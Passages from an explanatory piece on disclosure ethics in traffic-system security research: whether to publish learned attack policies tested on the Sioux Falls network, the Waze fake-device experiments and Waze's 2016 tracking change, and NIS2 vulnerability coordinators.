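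Publishing the code would give attackers little help for now, though their access to it is the argument against publication. The trained 2024 policy works only on Sioux Falls. The difficult part of a real attack is getting access to the traffic data that both learned attackers depend on, and the code does not provide it.

This could change if researchers train policies that work on unfamiliar cities with limited information. A policy trained on an accurate model of a real city would be riskier still, because it would amount to a list of targets. Researchers could publish the method and the test-network results, and give the city-specific policy only to the road authorities.

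Researchers studying flaws in live services need to be more cautious than those simulating attacks. The Santa Barbara team tested Waze on nearly empty roads in the early morning and stopped two tests when real users came near. Before the first write-up, they tried to warn Waze through several contacts at Google, but failed until one more contact passed the message on.

In April 2016, Waze began collecting locations only while users were driving, a change it described as a way to save energy. Wang and colleagues estimated that this cut the tracking data for a typical user by a factor of nearly ten. The change made users harder to follow, but the researchers still considered fake devices an unsolved problem.

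Researchers in the EU should no longer have to search for the right contact. NIS2 requires every member state to name a coordinator that passes reports of security flaws to the companies concerned and helps both sides agree when to publish the flaws. The coordinator must also accept anonymous reports, which may matter to researchers who fear being sued by a company.
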